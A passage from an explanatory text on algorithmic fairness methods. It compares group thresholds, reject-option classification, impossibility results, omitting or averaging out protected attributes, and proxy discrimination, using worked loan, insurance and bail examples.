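$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=B).$$

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for the people who would default:

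$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=B)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the last two rules because they found demographic parity seriously flawed. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving the best applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity also forbids perfect prediction when the groups' repayment rates differ. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 69 people in A and 54 in B, which violates demographic parity but satisfies the other two rules.

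The bank in the example violates all three. It approves 50% of A and 20% of B, and it approves 16% of A's defaulters and 4% of B's.

### A threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues' method uses only the score and the group. To achieve equal opportunity without changing anything for A, the bank has to approve 65% of B's 54 repayers, or about 35 people. Of these, 18 have high scores, so about 17 must come from the 24 repayers with middle scores. The bank can't tell repayers from defaulters within the middle band, so it has to approve about 72% of everyone in it, including 11 or 12 people who will default. This raises the share of defaulters approved in B to 29%, compared with 16% in A, so the decisions still violate equalized odds.

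The bank has to choose that 72% by lot only because the score has three values. With a finer score, it could lower B's threshold until the rates matched. Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity needs no randomisation when the score is continuous.

Equalized odds usually requires randomization, because two rates have to match across groups at once. Each threshold gives a group one pair of rates, the share of its defaulters approved and the share of its repayers approved. Plotting the pairs for every threshold produces the group's ROC curve. The curves of two groups may not meet at a useful point. But a bank can mix two thresholds by approving everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and approving people in between at random with a fixed probability. This lets it achieve any pair of rates on the straight line between two points of the curve. The bank then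 picks the most profitable pair that it can achieve for both groups.

In the example, it would approve 62% of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and 16% of B's middle scorers. These are the most profitable policies under each rule:

| Rule | Approved in A and B | Repayers approved in A and B | Defaulters approved in A and B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 20 | 65% and 33% | 16% and 4% | €4,550 |
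| Equal opportunity | 50 and 49 | 65% and 65% | 16% and 29% | €3,400 |
| Demographic parity | 50 and 50 | 65% and 67% | 16% and 30% | €3,350 |
| Equalized odds | 31 and 27 | 41% and 41% | 10% and 10% | €3,060 |

Equalized odds helps B's repayers slightly and hurts A's a lot. Equal opportunity can have a similar effect if defaults are expensive. If each default cost the bank €400, the cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity would be to reject about half of A's high scorers and approve nobody new in B. None of these rules specifies whether the bank should raise one group's rate or lower the other's.

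Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Their baseline was the profit of a lender free to set the most profitable threshold for each group. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the rule stops the lender from using that extra accuracy. These percentages compare the rules on one dataset but are a poor guide to a real lender's losses, since "default" meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which is much more common than defaulting on a new loan.

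They justify such costs by arguing that someone has to bear the "burden of uncertainty". Under a single threshold, the burden falls on creditworthy people whom the model can't recognise, and they can't improve the model. Under equal opportunity, the lender pays for some of its model's errors, which gives it a reason to collect better data. The argument is persuasive where better data exist. But if repayment depends mostly on events after the loan is made, such as a job loss, the lender pays and can do little to improve the model.

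The bank also needs to know how many people in each band would repay. If it has never lent to B's middle scorers, its own records can't provide that number.

### Changing only borderline decisions

Reject-option classification comes from a theory about how bias enters decisions. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, imagine an official who first judges each applicant on merit, giving a score $m$, and then adds or subtracts a bias $b$ depending on the applicant's group:

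$$m^*=m\pm b.$$

The bias doesn't affect the decision for a very strong or very weak applicant. It changes the outcome only for people near the boundary, so those are the decisions to correct. If $s$ is the model's estimated probability of a good outcome and the boundary is 0.5, the method picks out everyone with

$$|s-0.5|<\theta.$$

Within this band, it approves every member of the disadvantaged group and rejects every member of the favoured group. It leaves all other decisions unchanged. The designer controls the size of the correction with $\theta$.

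The method is easy to explain, but it can overshoot. Suppose the bank approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, 80 people in A and 60 in B. With $\theta=0.15$, the middle scorers fall inside the band and the low scorers outside it. The method rejects A's 30 middle scorers and still approves B's 40, so the bank now approves 50 people in A and 60 in B. A finer score would let the bank stop at a narrower band.

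Kamiran and colleagues try to avoid this kind of reverse discrimination by separating differences that have an explanation from those that don't. Suppose a university's medical school accepts 20% of applicants and its arts faculty 60%, and each accepts men and women at the same rate. If three quarters of the women and one quarter of the men apply to medicine, the university accepts 30% of women and 50% of men. The choice of programme explains the whole gap, so closing it would require favouring women within each programme. Kamiran and colleagues leave it to experts to decide which explanations count and admit that the choice is often debatable.

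The theory also assumes that the bias is a roughly constant amount added to a fair score. If an applicant's record results from discrimination, for example because poor schooling led to a low income, the score may be too low by much more than $\theta$. The applicant then falls outside the band, so the method leaves the decision unchanged.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The scores in the loan example are calibrated, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. A related property, predictive parity, holds if approved applicants are equally likely to repay in every group. It holds when the bank approves only high scorers, since 90% of its borrowers in each group repay. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. If the bank also approved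 middle scorers, 79% of A's borrowers would repay but only 70% of B's, because middle scorers make up a larger share of B's borrowers.

Chouldechova's formula shows why predictive parity conflicts with equalized odds. In the terms of the loan example, let $p$ be the share of a group that would repay, $v$ the share of its approved applicants who repay, $t$ the share of its repayers whom the bank approves, and $f$ the share of its defaulters whom the bank approves. Then

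$$f=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t.$$

This follows from counting people and holds for any decision rule that approves someone. Predictive parity makes $v$ the same in both groups, and equal opportunity makes $t$ the same, so only $p/(1-p)$ can differ. It is $69/31 \approx 2.2$ in A and $54/46 \approx 1.2$ in B. The bank would therefore approve 1.9 times as large a share of A's defaulters as of B's. The shares can be equal only if the groups repay at the same rate or the bank never approves a defaulter.

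So a bank that equalises the error rates has to give up predictive parity. Under the equalized-odds policy in the table, 90% of A's borrowers and 83% of B's repay. Under equal opportunity, the figures are 90% and 72%.

This conflict was behind a dispute about COMPAS, the risk score that US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that defendants labelled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both were right about the numbers. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a score whose high-risk label was equally predictive for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

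Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. They asked for calibration in each group and two kinds of balance: people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, repayers average 0.77 in A and 0.63 in B, and defaulters average 0.51 and 0.43, so neither kind of balance holds. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting all three requires data that are close to one of those two cases.

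These proofs take people's behaviour as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption. It first equalises the error rates by randomised post-processing, then changes what people gain or lose from the classification. By Chouldechova's formula, predictive parity can then return only if this change makes the two groups' base rates equal. A lender would have to know a lot about how borrowers respond to its terms to do this, but the result shows that the conflict isn't permanent. The conflict may also arise partly from how outcomes are recorded, as in Blum and Stangl's model, where the groups' true success rates are equal and only the recorded rates differ.

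### How post-processing compares with other methods

Post-processing is so simple that many researchers assumed they could do better by changing the data or the training algorithm. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this assumption on 11,000 models and six datasets. Hardt co-invented the method they tested, but the comparison seems careful.

Cruz and Hardt identified two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers often required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly, while their own methods only had to come close. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so an apparent gain in fairness might just reflect a more accurate model. To correct for these mistakes, Cruz and Hardt took each fairness-trained model and reset its group thresholds to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing",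 shows how good the model's scores are without the constraint. Researchers can then post-process those scores to the same level of fairness as the competing method.

In one study, researchers trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks based on US census data, using 20 combinations of algorithms. For each task, they selected the most accurate model after unprocessing and varied its group thresholds. At every level of fairness, its accuracy matched or beat that of all the other models, within the margin of error. An experiment on medical spending data gave the same result. Fairness-aware training still had some value, because on three of the five census tasks the most accurate scores came from a model that had used a fairness method. However, one of the best training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

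Theory helps explain the result. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that for several common fairness rules, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, the most accurate classifier that satisfies the rule applies a separate threshold to each group. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, more complex methods can therefore improve little on group thresholds. Models trained on tabular data often produce such scores. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where the scores may be less accurate.

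*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) extended the comparison to models trained on synthetic records with enough added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Reject-option classification and equalized-odds post-processing tended to give the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Giving some training records more weight also reduced disparities reliably but often lowered accuracy more, while methods that changed the training algorithm kept accuracy high but reduced disparities less. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) refines post-processing by choosing each group's error rates directly from the region under its ROC curve instead of searching for thresholds.

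Group thresholds can also widen the gap in approval rates between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied them in eight evaluations, in areas such as lending, criminal justice and healthcare. Where approval rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, the thresholds reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where the gap had been below 5 points, they widened it in 3 of 4. The five failures with large gaps all became improvements when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on data the model had not seen in training, which suggests that the failures came from noisy estimates rather than a flaw in the method. A small gap plausibly leaves little to correct except noise, but four cases are too few to establish how often thresholds harm a nearly fair model.

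### Objections to group thresholds

Under equal opportunity, the bank in the example approves 72% of B's middle scorers and none of A's, although both have a 60% chance of repaying. This violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, give the standard definition. If $h(x)$ is the chance that applicant $x$ gets a loan, then for any two applicants

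$$d_y\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\le\lambda\,d_x(x,x'),$$

where $d_x$ measures how different the applicants are, $d_y$ measures how different their treatment is, and $\lambda$ is a constant. If only the score matters, two middle scorers are at distance zero and must have equal chances, whatever $\lambda$ is.

Defenders of group thresholds can reply that two applicants who would both repay are alike in the respect that matters most to a lender, yet under a single threshold the one in A is twice as likely to get a loan. The bank doesn't know who will repay, so it can give such people equal chances only on average. I find the objection to group thresholds strongest where a score means the same in both groups, as in the example. It is weaker where the score is less accurate for one group, because equal scores are then worse evidence that two people are alike.

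A bank can't tell from the statistics alone whether its score profiles applicants by group. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score includes something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. Equalized odds removes this profiling. In the other, the score is the applicant's wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment, and equalized odds shifts the score by group, as a kind of affirmative action. The outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so Hardt and colleagues treat a violation of equalized odds as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

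*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes reject-option methods that use the borderline band to try to even out decisions between similar people as well as between groups.

Randomisation also makes some decisions arbitrary. Under equalized odds, the bank turns away 19 of A's 50 high scorers and can give them no reason except the draw. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) notes that equalized-odds post-processing picks the people whose decisions it changes at random. Narla found that the same program gave different results on identical runs because the toolkit used a random number generator. Fixing the generator's starting value made the results repeatable, but an applicant who lost the draw would then lose it every time, so the decision would be almost as arbitrary as before.

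A designer can often avoid randomising decisions. Equal opportunity doesn't require it if the score is fine-grained enough, and equalized odds may not require it if the rule allows a small gap between the groups' error rates. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of up to 5 percentage points removed all randomisation.

Group thresholds also require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. The bank may not have that information, and the law may forbid its use. But ignoring the group does not remove the disparity. In the credit data, under a single threshold, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default.

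Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, find that guessing each person's group and applying the matching correction generally fails to achieve demographic parity. They study models that predict a number, such as a salary, and calculate the most accurate predictions for a chosen degree of parity. Their method adjusts each prediction according to how much more common the person's other characteristics are in one group than in the other.

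The designer must also choose how to measure the remaining unfairness, which affects whose predictions change. If each person's group is known and the two groups are equally large, matched predictions might be 100 for one group and 80 for the other. Under one measure, the adjustment narrows every such gap by the same proportion, perhaps to 95 and 85. Under the other, it closes gaps up to a certain size completely, which could make both predictions 90, and leaves larger gaps unchanged. When the group is unknown, the adjustment depends on proxies under either measure, so people whose records are untypical of their own group can receive a correction meant for the other one.

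## Leaving a protected attribute out of training, or cancelling its effect

Group thresholds require a record of each person's group, but many designers withhold that record from the model. They follow the rule of fairness through unawareness, which Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, list among the standard definitions of fairness. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, specify that the omission must be deliberate, so the rule does not cover cases in which nobody has the data.

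Leaving a protected attribute out of the inputs guarantees that two people who differ only in the recorded attribute get the same output. It is also easy to check, because an outsider only has to read the list of inputs. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reviewed eight tools that American police forces, courts and parole boards use to predict crime or risk. All eight excluded race and six excluded education, but none excluded criminal history.

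The effect on accuracy varies. Virginia's sentencing commission found that race strongly predicted reoffending, but accepted some loss of accuracy by leaving it out because it was "standing in" for things like poverty and poor schools. Researchers who built a tool for predicting violence among psychiatric patients found that dropping race made only a trivial difference. A small loss means either that race carried little information or that the other inputs carried the same information, in which case leaving race out changed very little.

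### How other inputs take over the effect

Suppose that an outcome $y$ depends on a permitted variable $x$ and a protected attribute $d$:

$$y=a+bx+cd+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise that is unrelated to both. A linear regression that uses only $x$ estimates its slope as the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. Substituting the equation for $y$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=b+c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,d)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

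The first term is the slope that $x$ would have if the model also used $d$. The second is the part of $d$'s effect that the regression attributes to $x$ when $d$ is left out, which economists call omitted-variable bias. This bias is zero only if $d$ adds nothing to the prediction once $x$ is known ($c=0$), or if $x$ and $d$ are uncorrelated. Yang and Dobbie point out that this is a mechanical fact about regressions and holds whether or not either variable causes the outcome.

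Take an imaginary car insurer. A customer's expected yearly cost is €100, plus €40 for a sports car, plus €60 for a man. Of 1,000 customers, 400 own sports cars. Men make up 80% of the owners and 30% of the rest, so half of all customers are men. A model without sex predicts

$$100+40+0.8\times 60=188$$

for owners and

$$100+0.3\times 60=118$$

for everyone else. The gap is €70, although the car itself adds only €40. The other €30 is sex inferred from the car. The slope formula gives the same result: the covariance is 0.12 and the variance is 0.24, so the slope is $40+60\times 0.5=70$.

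A woman with a sports car costs the insurer €140 on average but pays €188, because most sports car owners are men. Under the rule, a man with the same car pays the same price. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) classifies this as proxy discrimination, or indirect discrimination, and concludes that unawareness does not solve the problem of non-discriminatory pricing.

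### Many weak clues

A single proxy like the sports car would be fairly easy to spot, but often many inputs each reveal a little about the attribute and together reveal a lot. Researchers call this redundant encoding. For example, a browsing history can reveal a person's sex through a combination of pages, whereas a first name on a CV can reveal it by itself.

Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women have some characteristic, such as a subscription to a particular magazine. A guess at a person's sex based on that characteristic is right 60% of the time. If several such characteristics are unrelated to each other within each sex, a majority vote is right 73% of the time with ten of them and 92% with fifty. No single characteristic is a strong proxy, so removing any one of them would barely reduce the accuracy.

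Better prediction of the attribute brings back more of the difference between groups. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in $d$ that a linear regression on the permitted inputs explains. Compared with a model that uses the correct slope $b$, leaving out $d$ widens the gap between the two groups' average predictions by

$$c\,R^2.$$

In the insurance example, the car explains 24% of the variation in sex ($R^2 = 0.24$), so the gap between men's and women's average prices grows by $60\times 0.24$, or €14.40. If the insurer had enough other data to identify everyone's sex, $R^2$ would be 1 and the prices would be the same as if the model had used sex directly.

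Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, expect proxy discrimination to become a more fundamental challenge as AI improves and datasets grow. The formula supports this prediction when the attribute really does help to predict the outcome. But more data can also reduce proxy discrimination, because a direct measurement of the relevant risk reduces $c$. An insurer that recorded how fast people drive might find that sex no longer helped to predict their risk.

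### Averaging the attribute out

The insurer can avoid the extra €30 by training the model with sex and then cancelling its effect. Training with both variables gives the correct slope for the car. When the model sets a price, the insurer ignores the customer's sex and uses the same mixture for everyone, 50% man and 50% woman:

$$100+40x+60\times 0.5=130+40x.$$

Owners pay €170 and everyone else pays €130. The gap is now €40, which is the effect of the car alone.

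In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), Pope and Sydnor proposed this method for models that assign prices or eligibility. They illustrated it with data from a US programme that refers unemployed people to re-employment services. They aimed to remove proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than banning contentious variables such as postcodes would.

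Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich introduced the same idea to insurance as the "discrimination-free price". *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes its two ingredients. One is the best estimate $\mu(x,d)$, the expected cost given all the information. The other is a fixed set of weights $P^*(d)$ for averaging over the protected attribute. The price that merely leaves out the attribute is also an average of best estimates, but with different weights:

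$$\text{unaware price}=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d\mid x),$$

$$\text{discrimination-free price}=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d).$$

$P(d\mid x)$ is the probability that someone with characteristics $x$ belongs to group $d$. In the first formula, the probability of being male changes with the car, from 80% to 30%, which is how the model infers sex. In the second, the weights stay at 50%. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the two prices are the same if the attribute adds no information about the outcome once $x$ is known.

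The next table compares the insurer's options, including a flat price based on neither sex nor car. The error is the root mean square of the difference between a customer's price and expected cost:

| Model | Sports car: man / woman | Other car: man / woman | Average price: men / women | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex and car | €200 / €140 | €160 / €100 | €185.60 / €106.40 | €0 |
| Leaves out sex | €188 / €188 | €118 / €118 | €162.80 / €129.20 | €26 |
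| Averages out sex | €170 / €170 | €130 / €130 | €155.60 / €136.40 | €30 |
| Uses neither | €146 / €146 | €146 / €146 | €146 / €146 | €43 |

Averaging out sex is less accurate than leaving it out, because the inferred sex carried information about cost. But the errors are more even. With averaging, every woman pays €30 more than her expected cost and every man €30 less. When the insurer leaves out sex, women with sports cars overpay by €48 and other women by €18.

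### What averaging out requires

The insurer needs to know customers' sex to train the model, even though it ignores sex when it sets a price. Such data can be hard to collect. Wang and colleagues note that European data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnic origin and religion, and that people may not want to disclose this information.

The method also does not equalise prices between the groups. Men still pay €19.20 more than women on average, because 64% of men but only 16% of women own sports cars. This difference is a flaw only if the insurer's standard is demographic parity. If the standard is that sex itself should not affect the price, the difference is legitimate as long as owning a sports car is a legitimate reason to charge more.

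In the example, the total income happens to match the total cost, but it may not when the effects interact. Suppose being a man adds €100 to the cost of insuring a sports car and only €20 to that of any other car. The average customer then costs €151.60. With weights of 50%, the insurer charges €190 for sports cars and €110 for other cars, and collects an average of only €142 per customer. The equal weights understate the cost of sports cars, whose owners are mostly men. The insurer could raise all its prices by about 7%, or set them as if 68% of customers were men. Either would cover the costs, but the second would charge sports car owners more than the first.

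*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative that reweights the probabilities used in pricing until the premium is no longer sensitive to the protected attribute. In a simulated portfolio where men cost more than women, the resulting premium lay between the best estimates for women and men for most customers, but for the riskiest customers it exceeded both. Removing the influence of a protected attribute can therefore make some people pay more than they would under the most accurate model, whichever group they belong to.

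Averaging also depends on predictions for combinations of characteristics that may be rare or missing in the data. To price a policy for a car that only men own, the insurer needs an estimate of what a woman with that car would cost. A linear model supplies one by assuming that the car has the same effect on expected cost for both sexes, but the data cannot confirm this. Strong redundant encoding makes the problem worse, because it leaves few people whose other characteristics are typical of the other group.

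Competition would also make it hard for an insurer to adopt these prices unless its rivals did too. A rival that merely left out sex could offer customers without sports cars €118 instead of €130. If those customers all switched, the first insurer would be left with the sports car owners, who pay €170 and cost €188 on average.

### Missed court dates in New York

Yang and Dobbie compared the approaches on 264,379 New York City court cases from between November 2008 and November 2013, all involving black or white men whom judges had released before trial. They wanted to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law let judges consider when setting bail. The inputs were all correlated with race. They resembled those of the Public Safety Assessment, a common American risk tool, and included age, current charges, past convictions and earlier missed court dates.

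Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same recorded characteristics. Leaving out race changed the weights of the other inputs as the formula predicts, but not by much. For example, a drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points when the model used race and by 7.2 points when it didn't. Because 12% of white defendants and 4% of black defendants faced such a charge, the extra weight lowered white defendants' average predicted risk more.

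Yang and Dobbie tested two ways of cancelling the effect of race. The first, Pope and Sydnor's method, assigned every defendant the average value of the race variable. The second fitted the model on white defendants only and applied it to everyone. This is like using the first method in a model where each input's effect may differ by race, but assigning every defendant the value for white defendants instead of the average.

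They then simulated releasing the 50% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. For comparison, 76% of the whole sample was black:

| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.61% | 8.35% |
| Leaves out race | 69.49% | 8.38% |
| Averages out race | 70.40% | 8.40% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 70.29% | 8.42% |

By Yang and Dobbie's rough calculation, averaging out race instead of just omitting it would have released about 3,500 more black defendants citywide over the five years, with 76 more failures to appear. They present this as a strong argument against the usual practice. The increase in failures to appear was certainly small, but the table also shows that omitting race achieved most of the change. Omitting it raised the black share of those released by 5.9 points, and averaging it out added only another 0.9.

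The direct effect of race limits the size of that second step. Because that effect was 3.5 points, the proxies could widen the gap in average predicted risk by at most that much, even if they revealed everyone's race. The gain also shrank as more people were released. At a release rate of 70%, averaging raised the black share by 0.37 points, and the model fitted on white defendants lowered it slightly. At 90%, averaging changed the share by only 0.05 points.

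The small loss of accuracy may not carry over to better models. Even with race, the inputs explained only 4.5% of the variation in failures to appear, so there was little accuracy to lose. The sample also contains only defendants whom judges released, about 85% of those who had a bail hearing. If judges released black and white defendants by different standards, the estimated effect of race could be wrong, and so could any correction based on it.

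Yang and Dobbie fitted the model on white defendants because discriminatory policing may have distorted black defendants' records. If white defendants' records are accurate, the model learns an undistorted relationship between past convictions and risk, but this does not correct the records of the black defendants it assesses. If police are quicker to arrest a black man, he may have three convictions where a white man with the same behaviour has two, and the model will still count three. Averaging out race has the same limitation, because it cancels what a conviction reveals about race but does not correct the number of convictions.

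### College admissions

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) oppose blinding a model to protected attributes. They argue that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses its predictions of applicants' success, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, but not how it makes those predictions.

They point out that a college must choose among black applicants as well as between black and white ones. However many black students it wants to admit, it should admit those with the best prospects, so it needs the most accurate ranking within each group. Leaving out race can distort that ranking by changing the weights of the other inputs.

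If test scores predict college grades less well for black applicants than for white ones, a model that leaves out race and is trained mostly on white students will give test scores too much weight for black applicants. For two black applicants, it might predict a grade average of 3.2 for Ben, who has good test scores, and 3.0 for Ann, who has good school grades. A model that includes race might correctly predict 3.1 for Ben and 3.4 for Ann. If the college has one place for the two of them, leaving out race means it admits Ben instead of Ann, whose grade average would be 0.3 points higher. A college that ranks applicants better could also use some of the gain in grades to admit more black students without lowering its average.

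Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues tested the argument on nationally representative data about American college students. Including race raised both the predicted grades of the admitted students and the share who were black. Phenomenal World's *Visible Constraint* quotes the paper as reporting that leaving race out reduced fairness across many estimation methods, objectives and definitions of fairness.

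The New York results appear to contradict this because Yang and Dobbie applied one threshold to everyone. The model with race predicted higher risk for black defendants, so it released the smallest share of them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues assume that the college may set a different threshold for each group. If it may not, adding race to the model can reduce the number of black students it admits. Yang and Dobbie favour separate thresholds on statistical grounds but doubt that they are legal.

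### Finding proxies

A designer can measure how much the permitted inputs reveal about the protected attribute by training a second model to predict the attribute from those inputs. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure proxy strength by the second model's AUC. This is the probability that the model scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the inputs reveal nothing about the attribute, and 1 means they reveal it completely. In the insurance example, the car alone gives an AUC of 0.74.

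Ceccon and colleagues also varied the strength of proxies in five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. They strengthened the proxies by adding a noisy copy of the protected attribute, or weakened them by removing the inputs most closely related to it. They also removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, then tested the models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation did less harm than researchers usually assume, while proxies combined with biased outcomes were far more damaging.

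The omitted-variable formula helps to explain this. If records understate a group's success, the error becomes part of $c$, and a model trained without the attribute still picks up the error through proxies. Training with the attribute and then averaging over its values would remove the error if it were the same for everyone in the group, but would work less well if the error varied with the other inputs.

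A high AUC means that a model could infer the attribute, but not that its predictions depend on the inference. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore provides algorithms for detecting and removing proxy use inside the model. It argues that measuring unequal outcomes doesn't establish their cause, which matters both for legal claims and for choosing a remedy. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson extend the approach to models that predict a number. They look for parts of the model that correlate closely with the protected attribute and influence the result.

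The sports car could meet both conditions, even though €40 of its €70 effect is unrelated to sex. Comparing the slopes estimated with and without sex as a variable separates that €40 from the other €30. Yang and Dobbie used the same comparison in New York.

Auditors often look for discrimination by comparing groups after controlling for other characteristics, but this can miss the problem. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) warn in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that the result can be wrong if the auditor controls for too few relevant factors or for irrelevant ones. An auditor who compared men and women with the same car would find no difference in the insurer's prices, because the difference arises from how the insurer prices each car.

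Most of these tests need data on the protected attribute. *Race-Aware Algorithms* points out that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse. Auditors can try to infer the attribute from addresses or behaviour, but Wang and colleagues caution that a weak inference can make a model's bias look larger or smaller than it is. A company could keep the attribute in a separate file, use it for training and audits, and never supply it when the model makes a decision.

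### Deleting every proxy

Some designers remove the proxies as well. The US Parole Commission dropped education, employment and family characteristics from its risk score because they were "heavily correlated with race", but it kept prior convictions. Removing some proxies can shift their effect onto those that remain. If unemployment predicts reoffending and is correlated with past convictions, dropping unemployment increases the weight on convictions, just as dropping race does.

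Removing every proxy for a protected attribute is rarely possible. Every input that Yang and Dobbie tested in New York was correlated with race, so a model restricted to uncorrelated inputs would have had no inputs left. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests a less drastic rule, in which lawmakers gradually develop caps on permissible proxy power. These caps would have to apply to the inputs together, because capping each variable separately would miss redundant encoding.

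Complete deletion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the insurer drops both sex and car, everyone pays €146. Women without sports cars, who cost €100 on average, pay €28 more than when the model leaves out only sex. Women as a group pay more than under any other model in the table, because deleting the car removes the main evidence that most of them are cheap to insure. In another market, the same deletion might help the disadvantaged group, depending on which of its members' characteristics lower their predicted risk.

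Danesi and colleagues instead recommend training first on all the variables that might be relevant, including sensitive ones, so that designers can examine how a model treats subgroups. Their argument is theoretical, and keeping a variable for examination doesn't settle whether to use it in decisions. If the insurer trained on sex and didn't then cancel its effect, it would charge a man €60 more than a woman with the same car.

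### Parity without the attribute

A designer may want equal distributions of predictions for each group but have no access to the attribute when the model is in use. Generali Lince and colleagues, building on work by Divol and Gaucher, show that the most accurate model of this kind infers the attribute implicitly. Besides the ordinary prediction, it needs a number that measures how strongly a person's characteristics $x$ point to one group:

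$$\Delta(x)=\frac{P(+\mid x)}{p^+}-\frac{P(-\mid x)}{p^-}.$$

Here $+$ and $-$ are the two groups, and $p^+$ and $p^-$ are their shares of the population. If men are the $+$ group, the insurer gets $0.8/0.5-0.2/0.5=1.2$ for sports car owners and $0.3/0.5-0.7/0.5=-0.8$ for everyone else. If the model were given each customer's sex, the values would be 2 for men and −2 for women. A noisy record of the attribute gives a result between these two cases.

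One version of the method matches people whose characteristics point to opposite groups and moves their predictions, $h_1$ and $h_2$, towards each other. The first prediction moves by

$$\frac{\lambda|\Delta_1|}{1+\lambda(|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|)}\,(h_2-h_1),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight parity receives. The more strongly a person's characteristics point to one group, the more the prediction moves. With $\lambda=1$, the price for sports cars falls from €188 to €160 and the price for other cars rises from €118 to about €137. As $\lambda$ grows, both approach €146. With the car as its only input, the insurer can therefore reach full parity only by charging everyone the same, as if it had deleted the car.

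An insurer that also used customers' sex could reduce the error slightly, from €43 to €41. It could give men and women the same distribution of prices, setting some prices at random, and still charge sports car owners more on average than other customers of the same sex. But women with sports cars would pay €170 and men with sports cars an average of €155, a difference that fairness through unawareness is meant to prevent.

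## Removing protected information from text and from a network's internal representations

The insurer could leave out sex because it was a column in a table, but a CV, letter or photograph has no such column. A CV may reveal an applicant's gender through a first name or a place on a women's rugby team, and their ethnicity through the languages they speak or the college they attended. A letter can also reveal the writer's dialect, and a photograph shows a face. Deleting every clue would leave little to assess, so designers either delete the most obvious ones or try to remove the protected information from the network's internal representations.

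### What a résumé reveals without a name

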